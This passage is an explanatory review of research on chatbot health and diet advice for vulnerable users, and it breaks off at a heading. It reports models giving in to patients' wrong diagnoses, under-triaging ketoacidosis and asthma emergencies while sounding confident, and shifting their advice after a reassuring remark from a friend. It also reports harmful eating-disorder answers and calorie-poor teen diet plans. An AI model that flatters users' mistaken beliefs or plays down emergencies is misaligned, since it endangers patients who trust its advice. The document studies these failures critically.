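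Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots agree with a user's wrong carbohydrate estimate, but there are good tests with wrong diagnoses. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. In each conversation, a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the correct one. In these close cases, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free consumer models at the time, did so 10.7% and 15.7% of the time. Claude never agreed that the patient had an invented disease, while Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, did so half the time.

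GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close beliefs, usually to something other than what the patient had proposed. Patients who merely expressed doubt got the models to change their diagnosis more often than most patients who named a disease. The models seem to react more to the challenge itself than to its content. Not every change was for the worse, since many cases were hard and the first diagnosis was often wrong.

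*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık et al., 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. The models gave in to a false claim 2.5% of the time when it was part of the original question, and 7.0% of the time when the user raised it after a correct answer. The rate for claims raised after a correct answer ranged from 0.4% to 14.1% depending on the model, and averaged about 5% when the user claimed no medical background. Ping and colleagues used general medical questions and a single challenge, while Manoranjan and colleagues used difficult diagnoses and three rounds of pressure. Someone who asks what counts as a normal glucose reading therefore faces less risk of a sycophantic answer than someone who keeps arguing about an uncertain symptom.

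Manoranjan and colleagues also recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, an AI wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited and misdescribed. Both contradicted the AI, but Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late. One case does not show how common this is. Riley's family was able to check the AI's answer with highly qualified experts, but by then he would not accept their correction.

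### What happens to doctors' advice

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots generally turn patients against their doctors. Across more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese hospital, they randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointment, and about 17% of those patients used it. The chatbot attached a caution to 69.7% of its general mentions of medication but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

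Treatment shifted in the same direction. The share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Much of the drop in prescriptions came from antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, which doctors in China often overprescribe, so it may have helped patients. But Chen and colleagues cannot rule out that some patients missed drugs they needed.

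The effect on adherence is less clear. Among surveyed patients, 84.5% of those with access to the chatbot intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without it. Yet hospital records showed no meaningful difference in whether patients attended, bought prescribed medicines or completed their tests. The records are better evidence because the survey reached only a minority of patients. If 17% of respondents had used the chatbot, about a third of those users would have had to change their intentions to produce the 5.5-point drop. That is possible, but users may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

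Neither measure covers whether someone keeps taking a daily medicine for months after the appointment, which is what matters most in diabetes. A caution about side effects could matter more for a daily medicine than for a short course of antibiotics.

### Whether people would be better off without chatbots

The case that chatbots leave at-risk users worse off rests on four premises:

1. Chatbots give some answers that are wrong by enough to harm people with little margin for error.
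2. Those people often cannot tell which answers are wrong.
3. They act on them anyway.
4. Without a chatbot, they would have done something safer.

The carbohydrate tests support the first premise, at least for estimates from photos. The evidence for the second premise is fairly strong for diagnoses, but it comes mostly from people judging hypothetical illnesses. The second premise may also not apply to someone who has counted carbohydrates for 20 years and can recognize a badly wrong figure. The third premise is true of some people some of the time. In the West Health survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI advice, but offering patients a chatbot in the Chinese experiment did not reduce attendance.

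The fourth premise is the least secure, and it depends on what people would do instead. Many would search the web. In *Patients' Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, a study of minor ailments, searching raised the share of correct self-diagnoses from 11% to 44%. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) found only a small improvement in diagnosis among 5,000 American adults, and none in judging urgency. Search results are also fragmented and can give prominence to severe but unlikely diseases, which feeds health anxiety, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the results. These summaries were still uncommon when Bean and colleagues ran their study, so their control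 group had a kind of search that is disappearing.

Others would rely on their own judgment. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 adults without medical training chose the right level of urgency in 60.9% of cases, compared with 58% for 15 symptom apps, so people are not obviously worse than the apps at judging urgency. People's carbohydrate estimates are often as far off as a chatbot's.

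Without a chatbot, some people would wait until the clinic opened. Waiting does little harm if the problem is a mild rash, and a chatbot could only cause needless worry or expense. But a few hours can be dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes who is vomiting. A chatbot that sends them to hospital is far better than waiting, and one that reassures them is no better or worse than waiting. The benefit therefore depends on how reliably chatbots recognise such emergencies.

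A clinician is usually the safest alternative, but the quality of care varies. UNSW (2025) reports a study that used simulated patients with unstable angina or asthma. ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, made the right diagnosis in 77.3% of 384 trials and outperformed primary care providers in China. But it also ordered unnecessary tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate medicines in 57.8%. Such medicines would be especially dangerous for someone who already takes several drugs for diabetes and its complications.

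A made-up example shows how much the alternative matters. Suppose a chatbot overestimates 15% of meals by more than 10 g of carbohydrate, a person's own guess does so for 30%, and reading the packet does so for 2%. If *s* is the share of meals for which the person would otherwise have read the packet, the rate without a chatbot is:

2% × *s* + 30% × (1 − *s*)

This is below 15% only when *s* is above about 54%. The chatbot would make someone who eats mostly packaged food worse off, but it would help someone who eats mostly in restaurants. Either person could get the benefits of both sources by reading the packet when there is one and asking the chatbot when there isn't.

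The argument therefore holds for people who give up a better source, such as a food label, a written sick-day plan or a diabetes nurse who answers the phone. It is much weaker for people who have none of these. A newly diagnosed person without a regular doctor may have the most to gain from a good answer, despite being among the least able to notice errors.

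## Whether chatbots recognise a diabetic emergency

Someone with type 1 diabetes who has felt thirsty and sick since the morning needs to know how soon to get help. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, such as a next-day appointment for someone who should go to hospital that night. Over-triage is the opposite error, and it usually leads to an unnecessary trip and a longer queue in the emergency department.

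Researchers often measure triage on a four-level scale. Level A means looking after the problem at home, B means making an appointment for the coming weeks, C means getting medical attention within 24 to 48 hours, and D means going straight to the emergency department. Doctors set the correct level for each written case, or vignette, and the researchers compare the chatbot's answer with it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) defines emergency under-triage as the share of D cases in which the chatbot answers A, B or C. A chatbot that answered D to everything would score perfectly on this measure, so interpreting it also requires the over-triage rate, which measures how often the chatbot rates cases as more urgent than they are.

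### Why early ketoacidosis is hard to judge

The first symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis are easy to mistake for a stomach bug. According to the NHS's *Diabetic ketoacidosis* page, they include thirst, frequent urination, stomach pain, nausea and tiredness, and usually develop over 24 hours but can come on faster. *Ketoacidosis and SGLT2 Inhibitors* reports that a person may have symptoms of poorly controlled diabetes for days or weeks before this, but that the dangerous changes in the blood typically take less than a day. An appointment "within 24 to 48 hours" could come after a mild case has become severe.

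*Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* (Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports that proper treatment has brought mortality from ketoacidosis below 1%. It also cites hospital death rates of 26% to 41% in sub-Saharan Africa and about 24% in Pakistan, and suggests late diagnosis and treatment as a possible reason. Hospitals in those places may also have fewer resources, so the difference does not show how much a day's delay raises the risk of death.

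A glucose reading alone can't rule out ketoacidosis. SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes tablets, raise the risk of it. In one series cited by Umpierrez and colleagues, 35% of people who developed ketoacidosis while taking them had glucose below 200 mg/dL. Ketones are a better guide. The NHS tells people to go to hospital immediately if their blood ketones are above 3 mmol/L, and to call their diabetes team straight away if they are 1.6 to 3 mmol/L. People who have the symptoms but don't know their ketone level should also go to hospital. Some of them won't know they have diabetes, since 6% to 21% of adults with type 1 first learn of it through ketoacidosis.

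### The test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product on 9 to 11 January, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. They then varied four details of each of the 60 vignettes: the patient's race and sex, an obstacle to getting care, and another person's opinion of the symptoms. This gave 16 conditions per vignette and 960 responses. Three physicians assigned one correct triage level to half the vignettes and two adjacent acceptable levels to the other half.

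For cases with only one correct level, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It chose correctly in 93% of responses at level B and 77% at level C, but in only 35% at level A and 48% at level D. In the other 52% of responses to level D emergencies, it chose level C, which was too low. When it was wrong at level A, it mostly recommended a scheduled appointment the person didn't need, and it never recommended an emergency department.

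The 52% figure was widely repeated without its context. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* told British doctors that the chatbot had under-triaged more than half of its cases. The true share was 9% (43 of 480) of responses to vignettes with one correct triage level.

#### Four vignettes

ChatGPT Health failed to send the patient to the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses (52%). The responses came from four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about ketoacidosis, and 28 of the 33 errors were in the asthma vignettes. The chatbot sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses, so Healthcare Brew (2026) was wrong to report simply that it did not tell such patients to go to hospital.

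According to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, all five ketoacidosis errors came from the version of the case with lab results. When the chatbot was given only symptoms, it chose the emergency department all 16 times. The patient was 23, had type 1 diabetes and felt thirsty and slightly sick. The lab results showed glucose of 320 mg/dL, ketones of 2.8 mmol/L and a blood pH of 7.31, which is slightly too acidic. The chatbot mentioned ketoacidosis in its explanations but treated details such as normal potassium as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it confused ketoacidosis with high glucose alone.

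Under the NHS's advice for home testing, someone with ketones of 2.8 should call their diabetes team immediately, so this patient is close to a borderline case. But the blood pH, which that advice doesn't take into account, gives the physicians a good reason to choose level D. Level C is wrong under either standard because it allows a delay of up to two days. The scale has no level for getting help the same day without going to an emergency department, and much of the later dispute stems from this gap.

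Four of the five errors involved Black patients and one involved a white patient. If the errors had fallen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. Race had no significant effect across all urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, but a meaningful difference remains possible.

One of the study's peer reviewers objected to basing such a prominent claim on four vignettes. In their published replies, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small and added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health answered correctly all 128 times. The reviewer then said that ChatGPT Health seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had suggested, and that the figure of 960 responses overstated the amount of testing because the 16 variations barely changed the answers.

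The reviewer was right on both points. Adding the textbook cases would reduce the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real users would get bad advice, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose to include. But the four vignettes show that ChatGPT Health could name a dangerous condition and still advise waiting.

ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent level in 72.7% of its responses to the 24 vignettes for which both C and D were acceptable. These answers weren't errors, but they are evidence of a broader tendency to advise waiting, because they cover 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and a possible blood clot in the leg.

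The chatbots' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the vignettes. In the psychiatric study of 15 chatbots, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency.

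#### When a friend plays down the symptoms

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested for anchoring, the influence of an earlier opinion on a later judgment. In half of the conditions, the patient passed on someone else's opinion, for example that a friend thought it was nothing serious. Where two levels were acceptable, ChatGPT Health departed from its original recommendation in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. The study's abstract attributes this to family or friends minimising symptoms, and reports that most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

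That majority was 21 of 40 changes, but eight of the 40 happened without any remark, and some remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (15 of 112 responses) than without one (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A friend's reassurance therefore seems to matter mainly when the right level is debatable, at least for ChatGPT Health.

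### The same cases in four formats

In March 2026, researchers in Australia replied that the test was more like an exam than a conversation. The prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words and choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions. One of the original study's reviewers had already called the prompts unrepresentative of real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that a fixed format makes responses comparable, and listed the forced choice as a limitation.

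The October version of the reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), contains two studies. The first tested five models on 17 new scenarios that language models had helped to write. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher when patients wrote naturally and the models could answer freely. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

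The second study is a better test because it used the original 60 vignettes, without the added remarks or obstacles. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered them in four formats, and two other language models graded the free-text answers on the A to D scale. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department, with ChatGPT Health's results from the original study for comparison. Cells with two figures show where the graders disagreed.

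| Vignette | ChatGPT Health | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 11/16 | 12/12 | 6/6 | 12/12 | 12/12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16/16 | 12/12 | 1/6 or 5/6 | 3/12 or 6/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3/16 | 12/12 | 5/6 or 6/6 | 7/12 or 8/12 | 12/12 |
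| Asthma, symptoms only | 1/16 | 4/12 | 1/6 | 0/12 | 2/12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

With the original prompt, all six models sent both ketoacidosis patients to the emergency department in every run. This suggests that missing ketoacidosis is not a general failing of chatbots. ChatGPT Health may still have that failing, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. They tested the six models through developer interfaces, while ChatGPT Health was a finished product running on a version of GPT-5 mini. The fairest comparison uses only the plain version of each emergency vignette. On those, ChatGPT Health gave one answer out of four below level D (25%), compared with 17% for the six models. This gap is much smaller than the one in the headline figures.

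A separate check in the same paper is less reassuring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variations of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, with the original prompt. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight variations without another person's opinion, but in only one of the eight that included it. One case can't show how common this is, but here adding a single remark to a clear emergency nearly always made Claude's advice worse.

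### How to score an answer in prose

The under-triage rate was 50% when patients wrote naturally and the models answered freely, which is the format closest to ordinary use. This is awkward for the reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, because the rate is almost the same as in the study they were criticising. Across all 60 vignettes, free answers to natural messages also scored slightly lower than answers to the original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%). In the March version, the researchers argued that format rather than capability caused the failures, but they have since withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation fixes triage errors.

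They argue that the 50% comes mostly from how the answers were scored. Every low grade was a C, given to an answer that told the patient to get medical help the same day. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, a typical answer named ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they graded "today" as "within 24 to 48 hours".

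This is a poor summary of the advice, because a patient without a meter who followed the advice would go straight to hospital, which is level D. On the NHS page, the right action also depends on a ketone test, so it would be odd to mark a chatbot down for similar instructions. The graders disagreed about what such answers meant. When the models answered the original wording freely, one grader counted one of the six ketoacidosis answers as level D and the other counted five.

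Doctors can also disagree about the correct level of care. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and disagreed with the original physicians that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed an emergency department. This was one person's opinion of a small sample that deliberately included difficult cases. The three physicians in the original study worked from published guidelines and agreed very closely with one another.

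But the low scores aren't only an artefact of grading. When the same patient's message ended with a request for one letter, the models chose D in all 12 runs. In prose, they put "today" first and recommended the emergency department only under certain conditions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues at one point call this identical advice in two formats, but they acknowledge elsewhere that the formats produced separate responses. The models may have given less urgent advice in prose, the format people read.

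Conditional advice is also harder for a sick person to follow, because they have to own a meter, use it and remember which reading means hospital. Even healthy participants in the Oxford trial of chatbot users often lost correct information between the conversation and their final decision. Some replies in the replication gave a glucose level of 250 mg/dL as one trigger for going to hospital. Someone taking an SGLT2 inhibitor who could check glucose but not ketones might wrongly conclude from a lower reading that they were safe. In another series cited by Umpierrez and colleagues, 71% of people who developed ketoacidosis on these drugs had glucose at or below 250 mg/dL.

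### What the tests leave out

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the original study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresents the chatbot's real-world performance. The criticism of the design is fair, but the claim about performance needs evidence from more realistic conversations, and in the replication a more natural format lowered the emergency scores. OpenAI also told Pulse that it continually updates the model, so results from January may not describe the current product. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, responded to the point about intended use by saying that people will ask the tool urgent questions whatever its maker intends.

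Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably fare no better than the patients in their vignettes, because real descriptions are less complete. That is plausible if the user leaves out an important symptom and the chatbot asks no follow-up question. It is less certain if the chatbot asks about ketones, which the study's prompt prevented it from doing. Another reviewer pointed out that people in obvious emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. This is more relevant to a stroke than to early ketoacidosis, which many people would not recognise as an emergency.

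Other tests have mostly found lower rates of under-triage, though none was specific to ketoacidosis. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* found that in 88% of their errors, the models advised more urgent care than was needed. With an ordinary prompt, they caught both emergencies every time but correctly identified only 13.4% of cases that people could manage themselves. That test also had only two emergency cases, so its perfect score is no more reliable than the 52% figure.

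The most useful test still missing is a conversation with more than one turn. In the replication, 60% of free answers recommended more urgent care if something the model didn't know turned out to be true, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance so that every model receives the same information. In a ketoacidosis case, the patient could report ketones of 3.4 mmol/L in one script and say they have no test strips in another. Under NHS advice, the chatbot's next message should tell both patients to go to hospital immediately.

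## Diet advice for other people at risk

A wrong answer about food can also harm people who take no insulin. A user is at risk when a harmful intake is close to a normal one for them, they rely on the chatbot because they have no better source, and they are unlikely to notice a mistake before it harms them. People who dose insulin from a photo of their lunch often meet all three conditions.

A person is much safer if any one of these conditions is not met. Someone with a severe peanut allergy has almost no margin for error, but a chatbot's mistake about a biscuit will rarely hurt them if they read the ingredients on every packet. A healthy adult who lets a chatbot choose every dinner for a month relies on it heavily, but a few badly balanced dinners won't harm them. The definition therefore applies to a person asking a particular question rather than to everyone with a particular diagnosis.

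### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case, a 60-year-old man with no known illness who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

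As he improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well without medication two weeks after he went home.

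He had a very small margin of safety, because people eat grams of salt and bromide is toxic in those amounts. The European review *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* describes adults who survived more than 6 g of sodium bromide a day, but high intakes caused drowsiness, rashes and loss of appetite.

He also had little chance of noticing the mistake in time. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea* gives bromide a half-life of about 10 to 12 days. Someone who takes the same amount every day therefore eventually carries about 16 times that amount in their body, but only a third of it has built up after a week, when they may still feel fine. By the time this man fell ill, the bromide had affected the judgment he needed to recognise the cause. The hospital's standard blood test also registered bromide as chloride, so his chloride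 reading was high even though he had given up chloride.

It is less clear how much he depended on the chatbot. He had read other sources, and the doctors never saw his conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They thought that what he read about swapping chloride for bromide was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its reply included bromide. ChatGPT mentioned that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

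The doctors could therefore establish what poisoned him and that one version of ChatGPT could mention bromide without a warning, but not what he asked or what it answered. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap to him, and that the doctors got the same suggestion when they asked about removing chloride from the diet. The doctors' question in the case report doesn't mention diet. If the man also asked a general chemistry question, bromide was a reasonable answer, though the chatbot should have asked what it was for. If he asked about food, the answer was plainly dangerous.

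Newer chatbots seem to handle the question better. For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put it and five common health questions to four chatbots in October 2026, and none recommended bromide. He judged the answers good but found omissions that a reader would not notice. The test was informal, and even if one answer in 50 recommended bromide, four good answers would still be the usual result. Newer models have also probably learned from the case because it was so widely publicized, so the question is a weak test of how they would handle a less famous poison.

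### When healthy advice is wrong for the patient

A chatbot that avoids bromide may well suggest potassium chloride, which many shop-bought salt substitutes contain. This is reasonable for most people but dangerous for some with kidney disease. Damaged kidneys remove potassium slowly, and too much in the blood can stop the heart, sometimes without warning symptoms. Potassium chloride is 52% potassium by weight, so 5 g supplies 2.6 g of potassium, about the daily limit in many potassium-restricted diets.

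Phosphate and protein cause harm more slowly. Phosphate that the kidneys can't remove weakens bones and hardens blood vessels over years. Protein leaves waste products that failing kidneys can't clear well, so doctors often advise people with advanced kidney disease to limit it. People on dialysis need more protein because the treatment removes some of it. A chatbot that writes a "kidney-friendly" menu without asking about dialysis will probably give one of these groups the wrong amount of protein. Blood tests can reveal the problem, but that may not happen until the next appointment.

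Chatbots explain kidney diets fairly well. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* tested answers about intermittent fasting with chronic kidney disease, using DISCERN, a standard checklist for patient information. ChatGPT-5 scored 4.2 out of 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.1. Both did well on describing risks (4.4 and 4.1) and worst on making clear how old their information was (2.9 and 3.0). But DISCERN rates explanations, so a chatbot could score well for explaining the danger of potassium and still suggest a day's menu with several high-potassium foods, such as spinach, lentils and bananas.

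Menus for sick people have been less reliable. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) cites a comparison in which ChatGPT's menus for people with chronic diseases did not consistently meet energy and nutrient targets, and sometimes included foods that could be clinically inappropriate. It also cites a comparison of several chatbots whose accuracy was particularly low for patients with more than one condition. Having more than one condition is common among people with diabetes, which is a leading cause of kidney disease.

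Advice that suits most people can also harm cancer patients. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI search summaries had included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the newspaper that patients need the opposite. The disease often reduces the enzymes that digest fat, so patients lose weight and usually need plenty of calories, with enzyme capsules to help absorb them. Patients who become too thin may not withstand chemotherapy or surgery.

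A patient would have trouble spotting this mistake, because low-fat advice is so familiar and the cancer itself causes weight loss. They may not have chosen to ask an AI, since the summary appears in an ordinary search. The Guardian's finding doesn't establish how often Google gave this advice, but it illustrates why average quality scores can mislead. Ruíz Núñez (2026), in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, proposes that evaluators flag serious safety faults separately, so that clarity and good organisation can't make up for dangerous content. This is only a proposal so far, but the principle is sound, because a simple average would give a respectable 4 to an answer that scored 5 for clarity, relevance and balance but 1 for safety.

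### Food allergy and coeliac disease

A single mistake in a chatbot's diet advice matters most for people with food allergies. If someone has a severe allergy, a trace of the food can set off anaphylaxis, an immune reaction that narrows the airways and lowers blood pressure, often within minutes. The person notices the mistake quickly, but only after eating. Their best protection is to check the label or ask the cook first, which also makes them less dependent on the chatbot.

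People with coeliac disease get less warning that a meal plan is faulty, because some feel nothing and could follow it for months. In these people, gluten, a protein in wheat, barley and rye, causes the immune system to damage the lining of the small intestine, which then absorbs less iron, calcium and other nutrients. Food sold as gluten-free may contain at most 20 mg of gluten per kilogram. A slice of ordinary bread contains roughly 2 g, as much as 100 kg of food at that limit. A chatbot's meal plan can still be unsafe after the bread is replaced if it includes soy sauce, which usually contains wheat.

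In 2023, Niszczota and Rybicka tested ChatGPT's diets for people with food allergies. Most of the diets avoided the allergen, but one supposedly nut-free diet included almond milk. Niszczota and Rybicka also found, as Bilen and colleagues note, that ChatGPT got the energy content wrong even when given a target. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but proving it would take a large test. If a chatbot were asked for 60 nut-free plans and none contained nuts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5% (3 ÷ 60, a standard approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, someone who requested a new plan every week would get two or three unsafe plans a year.

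### Pregnancy

During pregnancy, food can harm the fetus even when it does the mother little or no harm. Listeria, a bacterium sometimes found in raw milk and soft cheese, may give the mother only a mild fever but can cause miscarriage or stillbirth. Too much vitamin A, found in large amounts in liver and some supplements, can cause birth defects.

A missing nutrient can be just as serious. The tube that becomes the baby's brain and spinal cord closes about four weeks after conception, often before the mother knows she is pregnant. Too little folate by then raises the risk of a defect, so the first antenatal appointment is too late to correct advice that left out folic acid.

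The safety of a chatbot's answer can depend on whether the user has mentioned being pregnant. "Can I get everything I need from a vegan diet?" needs a more urgent reply about vitamin B12 if the user is pregnant, since a shortage can harm the baby's nervous system. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested five chatbots on 58 public questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The 290 answers were broadly useful, but all five chatbots produced some potentially harmful content. The differences in safety between them were not statistically significant, so switching chatbots would not clearly help. The study covered the general public rather than pregnant women, but it identifies the ability pregnant women most need from a chatbot, recognising when an ordinary diet question has become a clinical one.

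### When an accurate number does harm

A correct answer from a chatbot can harm someone with an eating disorder. For example, someone with anorexia might ask how many calories are in an apple, be told correctly that it has about 95, and use the figure to justify skipping dinner. A more accurate model would be no safer, and it might be worse if its precision made strict counting easier. The harm comes from the decision to skip dinner. The answer is reliable enough for that decision, so this isn't overreliance in the strict sense.

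Someone who is already underweight has little weight they can safely lose, and may turn to a chatbot to avoid a clinician who would object. They are unlikely to recognise the harm in time, because further weight loss feels like success. Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026), in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, warn that such advice could make existing eating disorders worse.

The problem came to public attention in 2023, when the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot called Tessa from its website after users reported that it had advised them to cut calories and weigh themselves regularly. Doctors commonly give such advice to people who need to lose weight, but it was harmful to people at risk of eating disorders. Tessa was built specifically to help this group, so a narrow purpose alone does not protect users.

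Newer models can still produce harmful content about eating disorders. *Beyond Simulations* tested chatbots with prompts designed to find out whether they would do so. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 18% of the prompts, GPT-5.1 to 58% and GPT-5.2 to 54%. Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, gave harmful answers to 8.4%. These rates apply to a set of risky prompts, not to all conversations about eating disorders, but they are strong evidence that a newer version is not necessarily safer.

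Less extreme questions tend to get mixed answers. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posing as teenagers asked about eating, weight and appearance. The chatbots recommended regular, varied meals and warned against extreme dieting, but in the same conversations they often gave tips for eating less, such as drinking water to avoid snacking. They also listed commercial diets on request, sometimes after the persona's age had come up. A teenager who wants to restrict their eating can follow these tips and ignore the balanced advice.

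Refusing to discuss food would also have drawbacks. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* says that most people with eating disorders get no diagnosis or treatment, partly because of cost, stigma and a shortage of trained clinicians. *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa* found that ChatGPT was good at giving information about the illness but weaker at practical help, and suggests that the information might lead people to seek treatment sooner. Barring chatbots from giving numbers would also fail the many people who count carbohydrates for good reasons. They include some people with eating disorders, such as teenagers with type 1 diabetes who skip insulin to lose weight.

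#### Diet plans for teenagers

Bilen and colleagues tested the diet plans that chatbots give teenagers. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity for a three-day weight-loss plan for each of four fictional 15-year-olds, an overweight boy and girl and an obese boy and girl. The prompts gave age, height and weight but no calorie target. The researchers compared the resulting 60 days of menus with a one-day plan that a dietitian had written for each teenager.

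The chatbots' menus averaged 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's plans. The paper's regression figures imply averages of about 1,530 kcal for the chatbots and 2,230 kcal for the dietitian. The limits of agreement ran from 82 kcal above the dietitian's plan to 1,473 kcal below it, so some days fell far short. A teenager who followed such a plan for long could have slower growth and weaker bones, and Bilen and colleagues warn that prolonged restriction can also lead to an eating disorder.

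However, the 695 kcal gap overstates the chatbots' error. Every prompt asked for weight loss, but the dietitian cut calories only for the two obese teenagers, by about 500 kcal a day, because guidelines recommend that overweight teenagers hold their weight steady or gain it more slowly. If the dietitian had made the same cut for all four, the average gap would have been about 445 kcal. The other 250 kcal or so is still partly the chatbots' error, because the prompts gave the age as 15 and the chatbots could have questioned whether the two overweight teenagers needed to lose weight.

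The chatbots' menus contained about 20 g less protein and 16 g less fat than the dietitian's plans, though both supplied a larger share of a much lower energy total. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* reports that the chatbots recommended too much protein and fat, and the study's discussion section contradicts its results by describing protein as 19.9 g higher. The biggest difference was in carbohydrate, which was 115 g lower and supplied 32% to 36% of the energy, compared with 44% to 46% in the dietitian's plans. Such a drop could cause hypoglycaemia in a teenager who takes fixed doses of insulin.

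Teenagers may have few other sources of advice. Bilen and colleagues cite a survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19, in which 31.4% had looked for information about healthy eating on the internet, including ChatGPT, and only 10.5% had asked a family doctor. A quarter wanted to be thinner, and 10.5% reported unhealthy weight-control methods such as vomiting after meals or taking laxatives. The survey doesn't separate chatbots from other websites, so it can't show how many of the at-risk students used a chatbot.

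### The BMJ Open audit

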